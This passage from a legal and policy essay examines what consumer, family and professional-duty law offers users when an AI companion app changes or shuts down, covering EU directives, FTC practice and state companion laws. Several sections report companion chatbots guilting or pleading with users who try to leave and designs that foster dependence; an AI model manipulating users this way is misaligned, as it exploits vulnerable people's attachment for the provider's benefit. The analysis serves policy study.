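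Companies make many of these changes for safety, and large awards for distress could discourage them. A company that had to pay for its users' grief whenever it tightened a filter might leave a harmful companion unchanged, and the most dependent users would have the largest claims. A duty to give notice avoids most of this problem, because the company could still make the change. A court can easily enforce such a duty if the company has promised, say, 60 days' notice before it removes a paid feature. Otherwise, the user has to persuade the court that the general requirement of good faith includes this duty.

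## Consumer law on changed and withdrawn services

American contract law entitles users to notice of a change mainly where the company promised it. In European consumer law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, requires advance notice of any change that does more than minor harm, and a company can't avoid this requirement through its terms of service. The directive has applied to digital services in general since January 2022 and has no special rules for AI companions.

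### What the Digital Content Directive requires

The Directive covers paying subscribers and many people who pay nothing. A user who provides personal data counts as a customer unless the company uses the data only to run the service or meet legal requirements. Free users of companion apps will often qualify. The AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief based on Rauh and colleagues' audit of five apps, reports that all five mention using users' data to train AI.

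Throughout the contract, the service has to *conform* to the contract's terms, including any particular purpose that the customer mentioned and the company accepted. It also has to conform to what customers may reasonably expect of a service of that type, including its functions, accessibility and "continuity". Advertising helps to set those expectations, unless the company corrected it before the sale or it couldn't have influenced the purchase. Replika's slogan about a companion who is always there might therefore carry some weight in Europe, even if an American judge dismissed it as puffery. A company can supply less than customers would normally expect only if it tells them specifically what is different and they accept that "expressly and separately", not just by agreeing to the terms of service as a whole.

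Article 19 deals with changes during the contract that go beyond keeping the service up to standard. A company may make such a change on four conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the customer nothing extra.
3. The company informs her of it clearly.
4. If the change harms her access or use in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. The message has to explain what will change, when, and that she may leave.

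She then has 30 days from the message or the change, whichever comes later, to end the contract free of charge. She does not have this right if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms.

### An abrupt persona change, step by step

The subscriber discussed earlier paid $69.96 for a year of Replika on 30 December 2022 and lost its romantic features on 3 February. Suppose she lives in Berlin, where the Italian order had no effect. Replika's terms specify Californian law, but under EU rules a consumer keeps the protections of her own country's law when a company directs its business there.

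She first has to identify what no longer conforms. That would be fairly easy if she had paid for the "spouse" setting and the companion now denied being her wife, but harder if the companion had merely become cold. The Directive lists "continuity" with accessibility and security, which suggests that the service must stay available, not that a character must stay the same. The EU's Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the Directive in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *European Citizens’ Initiative (ECI) ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’* (2026), so a wider reading that covers a companion's character remains open. The subscriber would need some evidence of the fault, such as screenshots, but Luka would then have to prove that the service conformed.

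Luka would next argue that it was entitled to change the app. Safety is probably a valid reason, provided the contract mentions it. A clause that lets a company change anything, at any time, for any reason would not satisfy the first condition. Even with a clause that did, Luka would have failed the fourth condition because it gave no warning.

That condition applies only if the harm was more than minor. Courts are supposed to judge this objectively, from the nature, purpose and main features of the service, so her grief alone would not be enough. Losing a romance that Luka had sold her would probably count as more than minor harm. A GPT-4o user would have more difficulty showing such harm, because ChatGPT kept its ordinary functions and a court might well treat a change in conversational style as minor. The Directive therefore protects people better when a company sold them a relationship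 than when they formed one with a general-purpose chatbot.

If the changed service doesn't conform, she can demand that Luka fix it for free within a reasonable time. This is the closest thing I know of in existing law to a right to have a companion back, and free users have it too. A company can refuse if the repair is impossible or would cost too much relative to the value of the service and the seriousness of the fault. Luka could hardly have claimed either, since it restored the old version after 49 days. A company that would have to run a large retired model for a few thousand people has a better case for refusing.

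If the company refuses, she can ask for a lower price or end the contract. Suppose she ends it on 5 March, 30 days after the change. Luka would owe her the price of the whole period since the change, 330 days, or $63.25. If Luka had followed Article 19 and she had left on the same date, it would have owed her only for the 300 unused days:

$69.96 × 300 ÷ 365 = $57.50

Luka's failure to warn her would therefore have cost it $5.75, and on its own, a refund that small gives a company almost no reason to warn anyone. National law may add damages, which the Directive leaves to each country, and regulators may add fines. Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many users at once, so the small size of each claim matters less than it does under an American class-action waiver.

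### What she can take with her

A customer who ends the contract can also ask for content that she provided or created, other than personal data. The company must supply it free of charge in a common machine-readable format. This would cover a character description or backstory she wrote. The company can refuse if the content has no use outside the service, relates only to her activity there, or is mixed with other data and too hard to separate. Members of the *My Boyfriend is AI* community have pasted character descriptions into new models with some success, which could count against a provider that might call them useless elsewhere.

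A different law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles her to a copy of her personal data whether or not she leaves. The copy will include much of a chat log, since most of it concerns her. Neither law entitles her to the model's weights or the company's hidden instructions.

### Unfair terms and unfair practices

Two older EU directives fill some of the gaps. Under the Unfair Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. The European Commission considers that a term may be unfair if it gives the company a broad power to end a service without a clear justification or reasonable notice. Character.AI's right to end a user's access "without prior notice" is an obvious candidate. Striking out the clause doesn't give the user any money, but it stops the company from relying on the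 clause as its easiest defence.

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids companies to mislead consumers or withhold information they need to decide on a purchase. The duty continues after the sale. A publisher that has decided to close a game, for example, has to tell the players, who might otherwise keep buying items in it. By the same reasoning, a companion company that has decided to remove romance in February can't sell "spouse" subscriptions in January without saying so. This protection is weak because the duty begins when the company decides, and outsiders can seldom prove when that was. Nobody outside Luka knows what it had decided when Kuyda assured users in January 2023 that it was taking nothing away.

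The same directive bans aggressive practices, including onerous barriers to ending a contract. The AI Accountability Lab's audit found a possible example. When users said they would stop using an app, companions often expressed hurt or confusion and asked them to justify leaving. Such pleading weakens the right to leave, though I know of no court that has treated it as a barrier.

The researchers counted 276 dark patterns in the five apps, meaning designs that steer or mislead users for the company's benefit. Replika, Linky and Paradot, for instance, score the user's relationship with a character and unlock features such as greater "intimacy" as the score rises. Replika also keeps a "diary" of what the companion supposedly did and thought while the user was away. The researchers also recorded 171 human-like design elements and 39 performance problems, some of them in features sold as premium.

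These numbers count designs rather than injured users. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that it is difficult to confirm how far the designs manipulate anyone, but treats their presence as enough to indicate the designers' intent. A count cannot show intent, since designers also copy one another's habits. The relationship scores are still useful evidence for a user whose companion later changes, because they show that the company encouraged her to invest in the bond and charged for its progress.

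Enforcement has lagged behind the rules. The brief's survey of European and British law mentions two privacy cases against companion apps, the one against Replika and one against Character.AI that had reached a preliminary decision in July 2026. The Italian authority brought both. The survey identifies no investigation of these apps under consumer law in Europe or Britain.

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Digital Content Directive. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, even after the company modifies it. If a changed companion no longer meets those standards, the user can ask for a repair or a price reduction of up to the full price. But the Act has no equivalent of the advance notice and 30-day exit in the Directive's Article 19, and it generally leaves out people who provide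 data instead of money. It does list terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company change digital content without a valid reason or end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide for itself that a company has used unfair practices and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

### The Federal Trade Commission

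The United States has no general statute on changes to digital services, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

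Kuyda's assurance in January 2023 might count as deceptive, and the FTC wouldn't need to show that any particular user had relied on it. The unfairness test also seems to suit an unannounced change, because users couldn't avoid it and didn't benefit from the company's silence. Injury is harder to establish, because the FTC said in its 1980 policy statement on unfairness that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The grief that users complained of therefore mostly doesn't count, though wasted subscription money does, especially when the company has taken small sums from many people.

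Two older cases involved promises of lasting service. In the 1980s the pest-control company Orkin raised annual fees for more than 200,000 customers after promising them that the fees would never rise. The FTC found this unfair, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1988. The buyer of a "lifetime" Replika plan could make a similar complaint if Luka started charging her again. In 2016 Nest switched off Revolv, a smart-home hub whose maker it had acquired. FTC staff wrote that buyers would not expect the seller to make their devices useless and that doing so could cause them unjustified injury. The staff took no action, partly because few people had bought the hub and Nest was offering refunds. On that precedent, a company that closes a companion and refunds its users is unlikely to face FTC action.

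So far, most complaints to the FTC about AI companions have concerned apps that go too far to keep people using them. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for a design that encouraged emotional dependence. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so it was not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

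Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, though many states have similar consumer laws that allow individual suits. The FTC lost its most direct route to court-ordered refunds in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

### Stop Killing Games

Neither Europe nor America clearly requires companies to keep a service usable after they stop selling it. Gamers have pushed hardest for such a requirement. In April 2024 Ubisoft withdrew its game *The Crew*, and everyone who had bought it lost access. The campaign that followed, Stop Killing Games, asked the EU to make publishers leave games playable when they end support.

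The request would not have required publishers to keep running servers or give up their intellectual property, and the organisers later explained that they meant only games not yet developed. They submitted the request through a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that the European Commission must answer if a million people sign it. The European Commission (2026) counted over 1.29 million valid signatures and found that the petition had reached the required threshold in 24 member states.

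On 16 June 2026 the European Commission refused to propose a law requiring publishers to keep games playable after support ends, because it considered the duty disproportionate. Publishers have the right to decide how others use their work, and server software may contain trade secrets. Keeping unsupported games playable would also cost money and might expose players to security and safety risks. The Commission offered instead to explore a voluntary code of conduct with the industry, and to cover discontinued services in a report on the Digital Content Directive due by the end of 2026.

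The refusal still contains the most useful official reading of what the Directive already requires when a service shuts down. EU law sets no minimum period of supply, but a company can breach the contract by ending a service sooner than customers could reasonably expect. If a customer pays in advance for five years and the service closes after four, the company owes her the price of the fifth. Where the contract has no fixed length, the refund depends on how the company marketed the service, how long such services normally last and how long this one lasted. The refund also covers in-game purchases that end with the game, and companies should return unspent in-game currency.

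Long-standing companion users would get more back under this approach than under the American pro rata calculation, by which someone who has used Replika's $299.99 lifetime plan for five years gets nothing. If a European court found that this user could reasonably expect ten years of service, they would get back half the price, about $150. The ten years are my assumption, and a court might well choose five.

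BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, told the European Commission that players mainly want to keep their games rather than receive compensation. The GPT-4o protesters had similar priorities.

The comparison with games helps companion users least on technical grounds. Some single-player games go online only to check that the player has bought a copy, so the publisher could remove the check and the game would still run on the player's machine. Most companions depend on a model that runs on the provider's servers and is one of its most valuable secrets. The safety objection is also stronger for companions, because an abandoned one might go on talking to a suicidal user with no one maintaining its filters, a more serious risk than the cheating that an abandoned racing game may attract. Although users have more at stake in a companion than in most games, a legislator who found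 the duty disproportionate for games is unlikely to impose it on companions soon.

Other governments are divided on the question. *Stop Killing Videogames* (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026) notes that the British government has no plans to change the law, while a Californian bill, AB 1921, would require games to stay usable in the ordinary way for three years after their last sale. A publisher that ended a game would have to offer some way to keep playing, such as an offline mode or community servers, unless security or legal reasons made that impossible. A state senate committee passed the bill on 29 June 2026. Counting from the last sale would make sense for companions too, at least for lifetime plans, because a company that expected to close would have to stop selling those plans well beforehand.

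### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

After the refusal, the campaigners turned to amending the Digital Fairness Act, the EU's next consumer law, according to Techdirt's *Stop Killing Games Pivots To Amending Digital Fairness Act In EU* (2026). Groups worried about AI companions were already lobbying over the act, but mainly to make companions less manipulative.

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in 2026 using profiles of vulnerable users. Replika had strong guardrails but still encouraged dependence, while Character.AI permitted deception and sexual content. Existing law dealt poorly with these problems. The EU's AI Act forbids some manipulative systems, but only if they cause significant harm, which often excludes psychological harm. The clinic and BEUC asked for a Digital Fairness Act that would ban addictive features, exploitative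 personalisation and chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. They also wanted easier compensation for psychological damage and stronger collective lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab asked the EU to add manipulative uses of AI to its list of unfair practices and to class companion apps as "high-risk" under the AI Act.

The European Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would start to apply 12 months after the final law entered into force.

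The proposal meets some of the requests. It would forbid companies to deceive or manipulate consumers through the design of their online interfaces, and the European Commission could extend the list of banned designs without a new law. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements. However, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes an option for users to switch off addictive features, which is weaker than a ban. One critic quoted in the article thinks the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". The games industry objected just as strongly, but because the proposal would heavily regulate how free games make money, Steininger reports in *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

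Two less prominent clauses in the proposal could help people whose companion is about to change. Under the first, a consumer could count as vulnerable because of a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair her judgment, as well as because of age or disability. That might cover someone recently bereaved who talks to a companion every night. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out the second in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*: continuing to use a service would expressly count as a decision about a transaction. A company that hid a planned change from a free user might then be acting unfairly even though she bought nothing, because she might have spent her evenings differently had she known. This is an inference from the wording, and a company would dispute it.

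### California's and New York's companion laws

Two American states have laws specifically for AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's, Senate Bill 243, in January 2026. The table lists their main requirements as enacted.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users it is an AI | When a reasonable person might think it human | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and every three hours |
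| Crisis protocol | Required for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and the company must publish it | Required for suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Extra rules for known minors | Reminders every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexual content | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
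| Notice, refund or export when a companion changes or ends | None | None |

Neither law covers continuity (bottom row), whereas China's 2026 rules against emotional dependence require companies to give notice. The disclosures wouldn't soften a loss much either, since the Soulmate users Banks studied grieved without mistaking their companions for real people. California's crisis protocol, which the AI Accountability Lab praises, is the only requirement that might help after a persona change. If a user tells the altered companion that she wants to die, the company has to refer her to a crisis service, but this doesn't help after a shutdown, when she can no longer talk to the companion.

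California's definition is broader than New York's. It covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, which could include ChatGPT. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a relationship, partly by remembering past conversations and asking unprompted questions about the user's feelings, so the provider of a general-purpose chatbot could more easily argue that its product isn't covered. If either state later adds a duty of notice, its definition will determine whether the duty helps people who used GPT-4o as a friend.

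### Would such duties freeze products and deter safety fixes?

Companies object that rules like these are unworkable. Video game publishers told the European Commission that a duty to keep games playable would force them to re-engineer their products. The objection is stronger for AI, because providers constantly adjust models, instructions and filters. If every adjustment might entitle someone to a refund, companies may leave known faults in place, including dangerous ones.

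Article 19 addresses most of this concern. It doesn't forbid changes, requires no advance notice of minor ones, and usually lets a company avoid refunds by keeping the old version available. The refunds would also be modest. Luka had 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023. If all of them had been on annual plans with half a year left, and 5% had used a right to leave, Luka would have had to refund about $437,000. A company would notice that cost, but it would hardly stop developing its product.

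Urgent safety fixes are a harder case. A company that discovers that its companion encourages self-harm should change it immediately, and advance notice might only give some users time to find a way around the new filter. Article 19 has no express exception for emergencies. A company could argue that such a fix merely keeps the service up to standard, so Article 19 doesn't apply, or that an hour's notice was reasonable. Both arguments seem sound to me, but a company that has to act quickly would prefer a clear rule. Legislators could let companies give notice at the same time as an urgent fix and explain it afterwards, while preserving users' right to a refund.

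The option of keeping the old version also gives a company that tightens its safety filters an incentive to leave the looser version available, because doing so can avoid refunds. The users most attached to a harmful companion are the most likely to choose that version. When the old model is worse at recognising a crisis, as GPT-4o was in Keeman and Keeman's test, a refund is the better remedy, even though many users would rather keep the model.

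## Family law and professional duties as models

Consumer law treats a changed or withdrawn companion as a faulty purchase, and the usual remedy is a small refund. Family law and the professional duties of doctors and lawyers start from one person's dependence on another, and they set out in detail how such a relationship may end. Before applying one of these rules to AI companions, we need to know why it exists and whether that reason still holds when the other party is a company and the companion is its product.

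### What Huntington takes from family law

In *AI Companions and Family Law*, the law professor Clare Huntington argues that lawmakers can learn how to regulate AI companions from the law that already deals with attachment. She accepts that a chatbot can't love anyone back, but says its users feel that they are in a relationship, which makes them easier to hurt. In Columbia Law School's interview *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*, she says that users are really in a relationship "with a tech company".

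Huntington uses Harry Harlow's experiments with infant rhesus monkeys to show how strong the need for attachment is. Harlow gave the monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. Even those that got their milk from the wire mother clung to the cloth one for about 15 hours a day and turned to it under stress. But the cloth mother didn't give them what they needed, and they grew into listless adolescents who later abused their own young. The comparison with AI companions is loose, because Harlow's monkeys had no real mother and most users have at least some human company.

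Huntington argues that the state has an interest in supporting good relationships and limiting the harm in bad ones, especially where one side holds most of the power. If the law stays out of a violent home, the stronger person remains in control, so staying out is also a choice. She thinks the same is true when a company designs a companion to attract attachment and then profits from long use.

How far the law should intervene depends partly on age. A court can remove a child from a dangerous parent even if the child objects, whereas an abused adult can normally decide whether to seek a civil protection order. Huntington would similarly consider warning labels and crisis messages for adults, but age limits and less human-like design for minors. She also wants something like licensing. Anyone may comfort a friend, but people who sell therapy or take in foster children need training and a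 licence. A company that markets a therapy bot should have to show evidence that the bot works and keep romance out of it.

She expects such rules to come from the states, which have traditionally governed family relationships, and thinks rules for children will win the broadest support. New York and California have since passed their companion laws. Virginia's legislature has considered two chatbot bills, according to JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

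Huntington does not propose that courts treat a companion as a spouse, or that users should have a family-law claim when one harms them. She concedes that companions may resemble friends more than relatives, and that family law does not regulate friendship. Her draft goes further in one remark, suggesting that the law could perhaps treat a companion like a person because it feels like one to its user. In the later interview, she resists treating chatbots as people. The later view is better, since nothing else in her argument requires the companion to be a person.

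Robert Mahari of Stanford's CodeX Center told Hendrix (2025), in *AI Companions and the Law*, that people generally don't want the government telling them whom or how to love. Huntington replied that the law already decides which relationships to recognise and deals with harm inside them. She is right about family law as a whole, but her argument is weakest for the adults who grieved over Replika and GPT-4o, because family law is, in her words, "very cautious about regulating the emotional aspects of relationships between adults", and only about a third of states recognise emotional abuse between partners.

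Huntington works out detailed lessons only for the risks of addiction, abuse and loss of privacy. To address the abrupt end of an AI companion, we have to look at how family law handles the end of relationships between people.

### Separation and notice

In California, a divorce can't become final until six months after one spouse serves papers on the other, according to the commercial guide Divorce.law. In the meantime, automatic court orders forbid either spouse to sell property without consent or cancel the other's insurance. The delay gives the couple time to reconsider, and to settle who gets the house and how to look after the children.

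The rule delays only the legal end of the marriage. A husband can still move out on the first day and never speak to his wife again, because no court would make him keep her company.

When a company ends a companion, users need time to put their affairs in order, which may include saving conversations, finishing a story or finding other support. There is also a good case for a freeze like the one in divorce, so that the company can't delete histories or sell new lifetime plans during that time. The hope of reconciliation, one reason for waiting periods in divorce, doesn't justify a delay here. Luka had no dispute with its users to resolve, and users who hope for a reversal tend to get stuck.

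The husband's freedom, however, has no counterpart with an AI companion. Requiring a company to run its software for another month costs it money but forces nobody into intimacy (though that would be an open question if the AI had moral status). A notice rule can therefore keep the companion available until the notice period ends, which divorce law can't do with a spouse.

Such a rule should bind only the company. A waiting period for divorce applies to both spouses, but a user should be able to leave a companion the same day. Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, an article on Huntington's work, suggests that regulators ask whether a system's design lets users detach at all. It cites a 2025 study in which De Freitas's team examined 1,200 farewell messages from chatbots. More than a third used manipulative tactics, such as guilt, to keep the user from leaving.

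California's six-month wait is a poor guide to how long the notice should be, because a divorcing couple may have a household to divide. A user may need much less time, and someone in an unhealthy bond may be better off with a shorter notice period.

### Support after long reliance

After a divorce, a court can order one spouse to keep supporting the other. Huntington gives one of the main reasons, which is that a spouse who did most of the caring often gave up earning power to do it and would bear that loss alone without support or a share of the property. The length of the marriage also matters. In California, support after a marriage of less than ten years generally lasts about half as long as the marriage.

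Unmarried partners have a weaker claim, and the leading case is *Marvin v. Marvin* (1976). Michelle Marvin said that she had given up her career as an entertainer to live with the actor Lee Marvin, and that he had promised to support her for life. California's Supreme Court held that courts should enforce agreements between unmarried partners, except where the agreement amounts to payment for sex, and that they may infer an agreement from how the couple behaved. The trial judge then found that the Marvins had made no agreement, express or implied, but still awarded her $104,000 to retrain and support herself. An appeal court overturned the award in 1981 because Lee Marvin had done her no legal wrong and had not profited unjustly.

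A Replika user might argue from Luka's conduct. The company sold "spouse" status and let users exchange vows, which looks like an implied promise that the marriage would last. But unlike the Marvins, who had no written contract, Luka's users accepted terms of service, and courts rarely infer a promise that contradicts an express agreement on the same subject.

The reason for spousal support doesn't apply well to AI companions either. Most users have not given up a career for the company's benefit. They paid a fee, perhaps supplied some training data, and received conversation in return. Support was also never meant to compensate for grief. Many American states have abolished lawsuits for breach of a promise to marry, partly because courts were poor at putting a dollar value on emotional harm. A user who wants money for distress would find more help in the English holiday cases than in family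 law.

People who build popular characters on a platform such as Character.AI have a better case, because their unpaid work attracts other users. *Marvin* allows a partner to claim the reasonable value of services, minus the value of any support received, if the partner worked expecting a reward. A creator who could prove she expected one might have a similar claim if the company shut her out and kept using the character. Her claim would be for her work and would not depend on her feelings for the character.

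Support also poses a problem because it grows with the length of the relationship. If companies owed the most to users who had relied on a companion longest, they would have a reason to cut those users off before the amount owed increased. Users who had given up the most human contact might also receive the largest awards.

The trial judge's idea in *Marvin* is more attractive. He tried to award money to help with a transition rather than to compensate for the past. A company that ends a companion could similarly help pay for a few months of counselling or peer support for users who need it. But the appeal court's decision suggests that judges are unlikely to order this unless the company has broken a duty, so a legislature would have to create one.

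### Pets in divorce

The law classifies animals as property in all 50 states, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Illinois Becomes Second State to Require Courts to Consider Well-being* notes. Courts deciding who keeps the dog after a divorce therefore used to ask mainly who owned it, and many still do. The Fund's *What To Do If You Are Involved in a Custody Battle* lists eight states and the District of Columbia that passed laws between 2016 and 2024 requiring or allowing courts to consider more than ownership.

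Pet custody laws let a judge take a relationship seriously without declaring the animal a person, but their wording concerns the animal's welfare, not the owner's attachment. This limits their use as a model for AI companions. Illinois judges must consider "the well-being of the companion animal". In California, judges may consider the pet's "care", which the statute (FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code*) defines to include food, water, veterinary treatment, shelter and the prevention of cruelty. Arkow (2026), in *Divorce Custody Laws by State & Province*, groups such statutes as laws that let courts award animals in the animals' best interests. A judge who gives the dog to the spouse who feeds and walks it may well protect a human bond, but only as a side effect. A law that takes no position on whether an AI companion has interests can't be based on the companion's welfare.

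The parties are also different. In a pet-custody case, both spouses have some claim to the dog, and the judge chooses between them. When a companion service closes, the user's dispute is with the company that made and runs the companion. That company is comparable to the dog's breeder, and no pet-custody statute imposes any duty on the breeder.

The model would suit a less common dispute, between two people who shared a companion. For example, a couple might build a chatbot from the messages of their dead child, using one partner's account, and then divorce. A law could let the court award the account to whoever would suffer more without it. Because a chatbot can be copied, unlike a dog, the court might instead order the company to give each parent a copy. The law would have to name the parents' attachment as the test, since the pet statutes don't. It could safely borrow their vocabulary,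 because the Illinois and California statutes both refer to assigning "ownership" and don't use the word "custody".

### How doctors and lawyers withdraw

A doctor may stop treating a patient who still needs care only after the patient has had a reasonable chance to find it elsewhere. American courts call a breach of this rule abandonment. In *Ricks v. Budge* (1937), a doctor refused to go on treating a man's badly infected hand because of an unpaid bill, and Utah's highest court held that a jury could find him liable. The American Medical Association's code of ethics asks doctors to warn patients early enough for them to find someone else, and to help transfer their care. Doctors commonly give thirty days' notice.

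The American Bar Association's model rule for lawyers is more specific. A lawyer who withdraws from a case must take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as:

- giving reasonable notice
- allowing time to hire another lawyer
- handing over the papers that belong to the client
- refunding any fee the lawyer hasn't yet earned.

These rules exist because the professional accepted a role, the client came to depend on it, and a sudden gap in service can do harm that the client can't prevent alone. A doctor, for example, can still retire or close an unprofitable practice, so long as the patients have fair warning.

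Most of this reasoning applies to a company that sells companionship. The company invited the dependence, holds the records, and is the only party that knows when the service will end. Courts could apply a similar rule without deciding whether the AI has moral status, just as the rule for lawyers doesn't depend on how the client feels about the lawyer.

The duty to refer is harder to apply to AI companions. A new doctor can treat the same infection from the same notes, but no other company could supply Lily Rose. Sending a grieving user to a rival app might also shift an unhealthy dependence to that app. A sensible referral would usually be to human help, such as a support group or a therapist.

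The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to end therapy when it becomes reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit or is being harmed by it. Before ending it, they must normally prepare the client and suggest alternatives where appropriate. A duty to end a harmful relationship, and to do so carefully, suits Chen, whose chatbot of her former boyfriend kept her in the past, better than any right to continuity would.

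Medicine also offers a model for urgent safety fixes. A doctor who learns that a drug is dangerous stops prescribing it, or tapers it if sudden withdrawal would be worse, but keeps seeing the patient. A company that has to tighten a filter overnight could likewise explain the change right away and offer help to anyone it upsets.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, doctors and lawyers owe these duties to people they have accepted as patients or clients, and most companion companies deny offering such a relationship. The law doesn't count AI companions as therapists, so, as Columbia University notes, users get the feel of therapy without its safeguards. Second, an abandoned patient has to prove that the gap in care caused an injury, and a companion user would struggle to separate grief over the loss from the extra grief caused by the lack of warning. If a legislature adopted the rule,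 users could claim a fixed sum for the company's failure to warn them more easily than damages for distress.

### Fiduciaries and the duty of loyalty

Doctors and lawyers are also *fiduciaries*, people whom the law requires to act for someone who has trusted them with power or private information. Their central duty is loyalty, which forbids them to use that position against the person's interests. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a similar standard for chatbots that present themselves as advisers or confidants. Such a chatbot would disclose conflicts of interest, keep confidences, and not prolong conversations at the expense of the user's mental health. Erickson often describes the chatbot itself as the fiduciary but accepts that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy it, which is the only version that avoids the question of the AI's status.

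TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the idea to Ian Kerr, who suggested in 2001 that some online services stand in a fiduciary relationship to their users. Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, later popularized it under the name *information fiduciaries*. He argued that companies such as Facebook and Google, which collect personal data from people who can't see how it is used, should owe those people loyalty, care and confidentiality.

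Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of such companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and reveal more. Defenders can reply that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would come first. That reply works if the duty is clear, but a vague duty leaves directors wide discretion to favour shareholders.

William Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, gives another reason why Balkin's proposal never took hold in law. A social network doesn't act on users' behalf for a defined purpose, and users don't really delegate anything to it or make themselves vulnerable by trusting it. By marketing AI systems as therapists and companions, companies now cultivate the features that social networks lacked. Marks thinks courts could impose fiduciary duties on some of these companies without new legislation, and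 that companies should not be able to escape those duties through their terms of service.

Whether the duties apply would depend on how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how users relied on it. Marks's spectrum runs from systems sold for a role that fiduciaries traditionally fill to systems that never claimed the authority users project onto them. Replika isn't quite at the first end, because trust alone does not generally make a friend or spouse a fiduciary, but it comes much closer than ChatGPT. A company that advertised a general assistant would owe less to a user who fell in love with the assistant, though this would be less clear if the chatbot had spent months declaring its love in return.

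Erickson stresses that loyalty "does not imply an unending commitment", so a company could close a service that lost money or retire a model that had become too expensive to run. It could not have its companions beg users for money to stay alive. Charging for the return of a lost companion is a borderline case. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, it may simply have been covering the cost of running an old model. Withdrawing a companion in order to sell it back would be clearly disloyal, but outsiders would find that motive hard to prove.

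For AI companions, a broad fiduciary duty to act in each user's best interests is harder to defend than a narrow duty not to exploit her, because the company would have to judge whether a bond was good for her and might end it against her wishes. Erickson acknowledges this tension and suggests that a fiduciary chatbot should behave like an adviser, for instance by answering a question about vaping and warning of the risks.

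Legislators have not kept the duties of loyalty and care separate. North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, a 2025 proposal, would have given companion platforms a "duty of loyalty". *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025), which supports such duties, describes this one as a requirement to ensure safety, detect emergencies and prevent harmful dependence. Those are mostly matters of care, because a platform could fail at all of them through incompetence, without putting its own interests ahead of its users'.

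### An open-ended duty of care

A duty of care requires someone to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to another person. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that people who sue chatbot companies already typically combine product liability with a negligence claim that the company had a duty to provide reasonable safeguards. In 2025, the judge in the lawsuit over the death of the 14-year-old Character.AI user allowed all but one of its ten or so claims to proceed. These cases concern what a companion did to someone who was using it. A user who sued over a shutdown would face another obstacle, because American courts seldom allow negligence claims for emotional harm alone. They make exceptions for some relationships and undertakings in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress, but nobody has established that running an AI companion is one.

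Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, want legislators to go much further. After comparing Australia's online safety code, the New York and Californian laws and OpenAI's own policies, they conclude that all of these deal with particular harms but do not address the underlying imbalance of power. Companion companies control an intimate relationship and can use it to control their users. The paper relies on a principle, which it finds in many areas of law, that powerful parties who benefit from others' reliance owe them something in return. It proposes a general duty on providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. This duty of care therefore includes much of what other writers call loyalty.

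The duty would be deliberately open-ended. Britain planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but under pressure for certainty it adopted fairly specific rules instead, and a company that follows them is protected. Fraser and colleagues want to avoid that outcome. Regulators and companies would develop guidance together, but following a checklist would not be enough to show that a company had met its duty. Fraser and colleagues suggest that courts could limit the duty through familiar ideas such as reasonableness, and they leave the detailed theory for later work.

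The think tank ITIF objects to this kind of law. Its *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* criticises North Carolina's bill because existing cases don't define such a duty for online services. A company that can't tell what the law requires may overcorrect to avoid liability and make companions harder to use for minors, or even for everyone. ITIF prefers targeted rules, such as clear disclosures, limits on gambling-like rewards and the involvement of licensed professionals in mental health chatbots.

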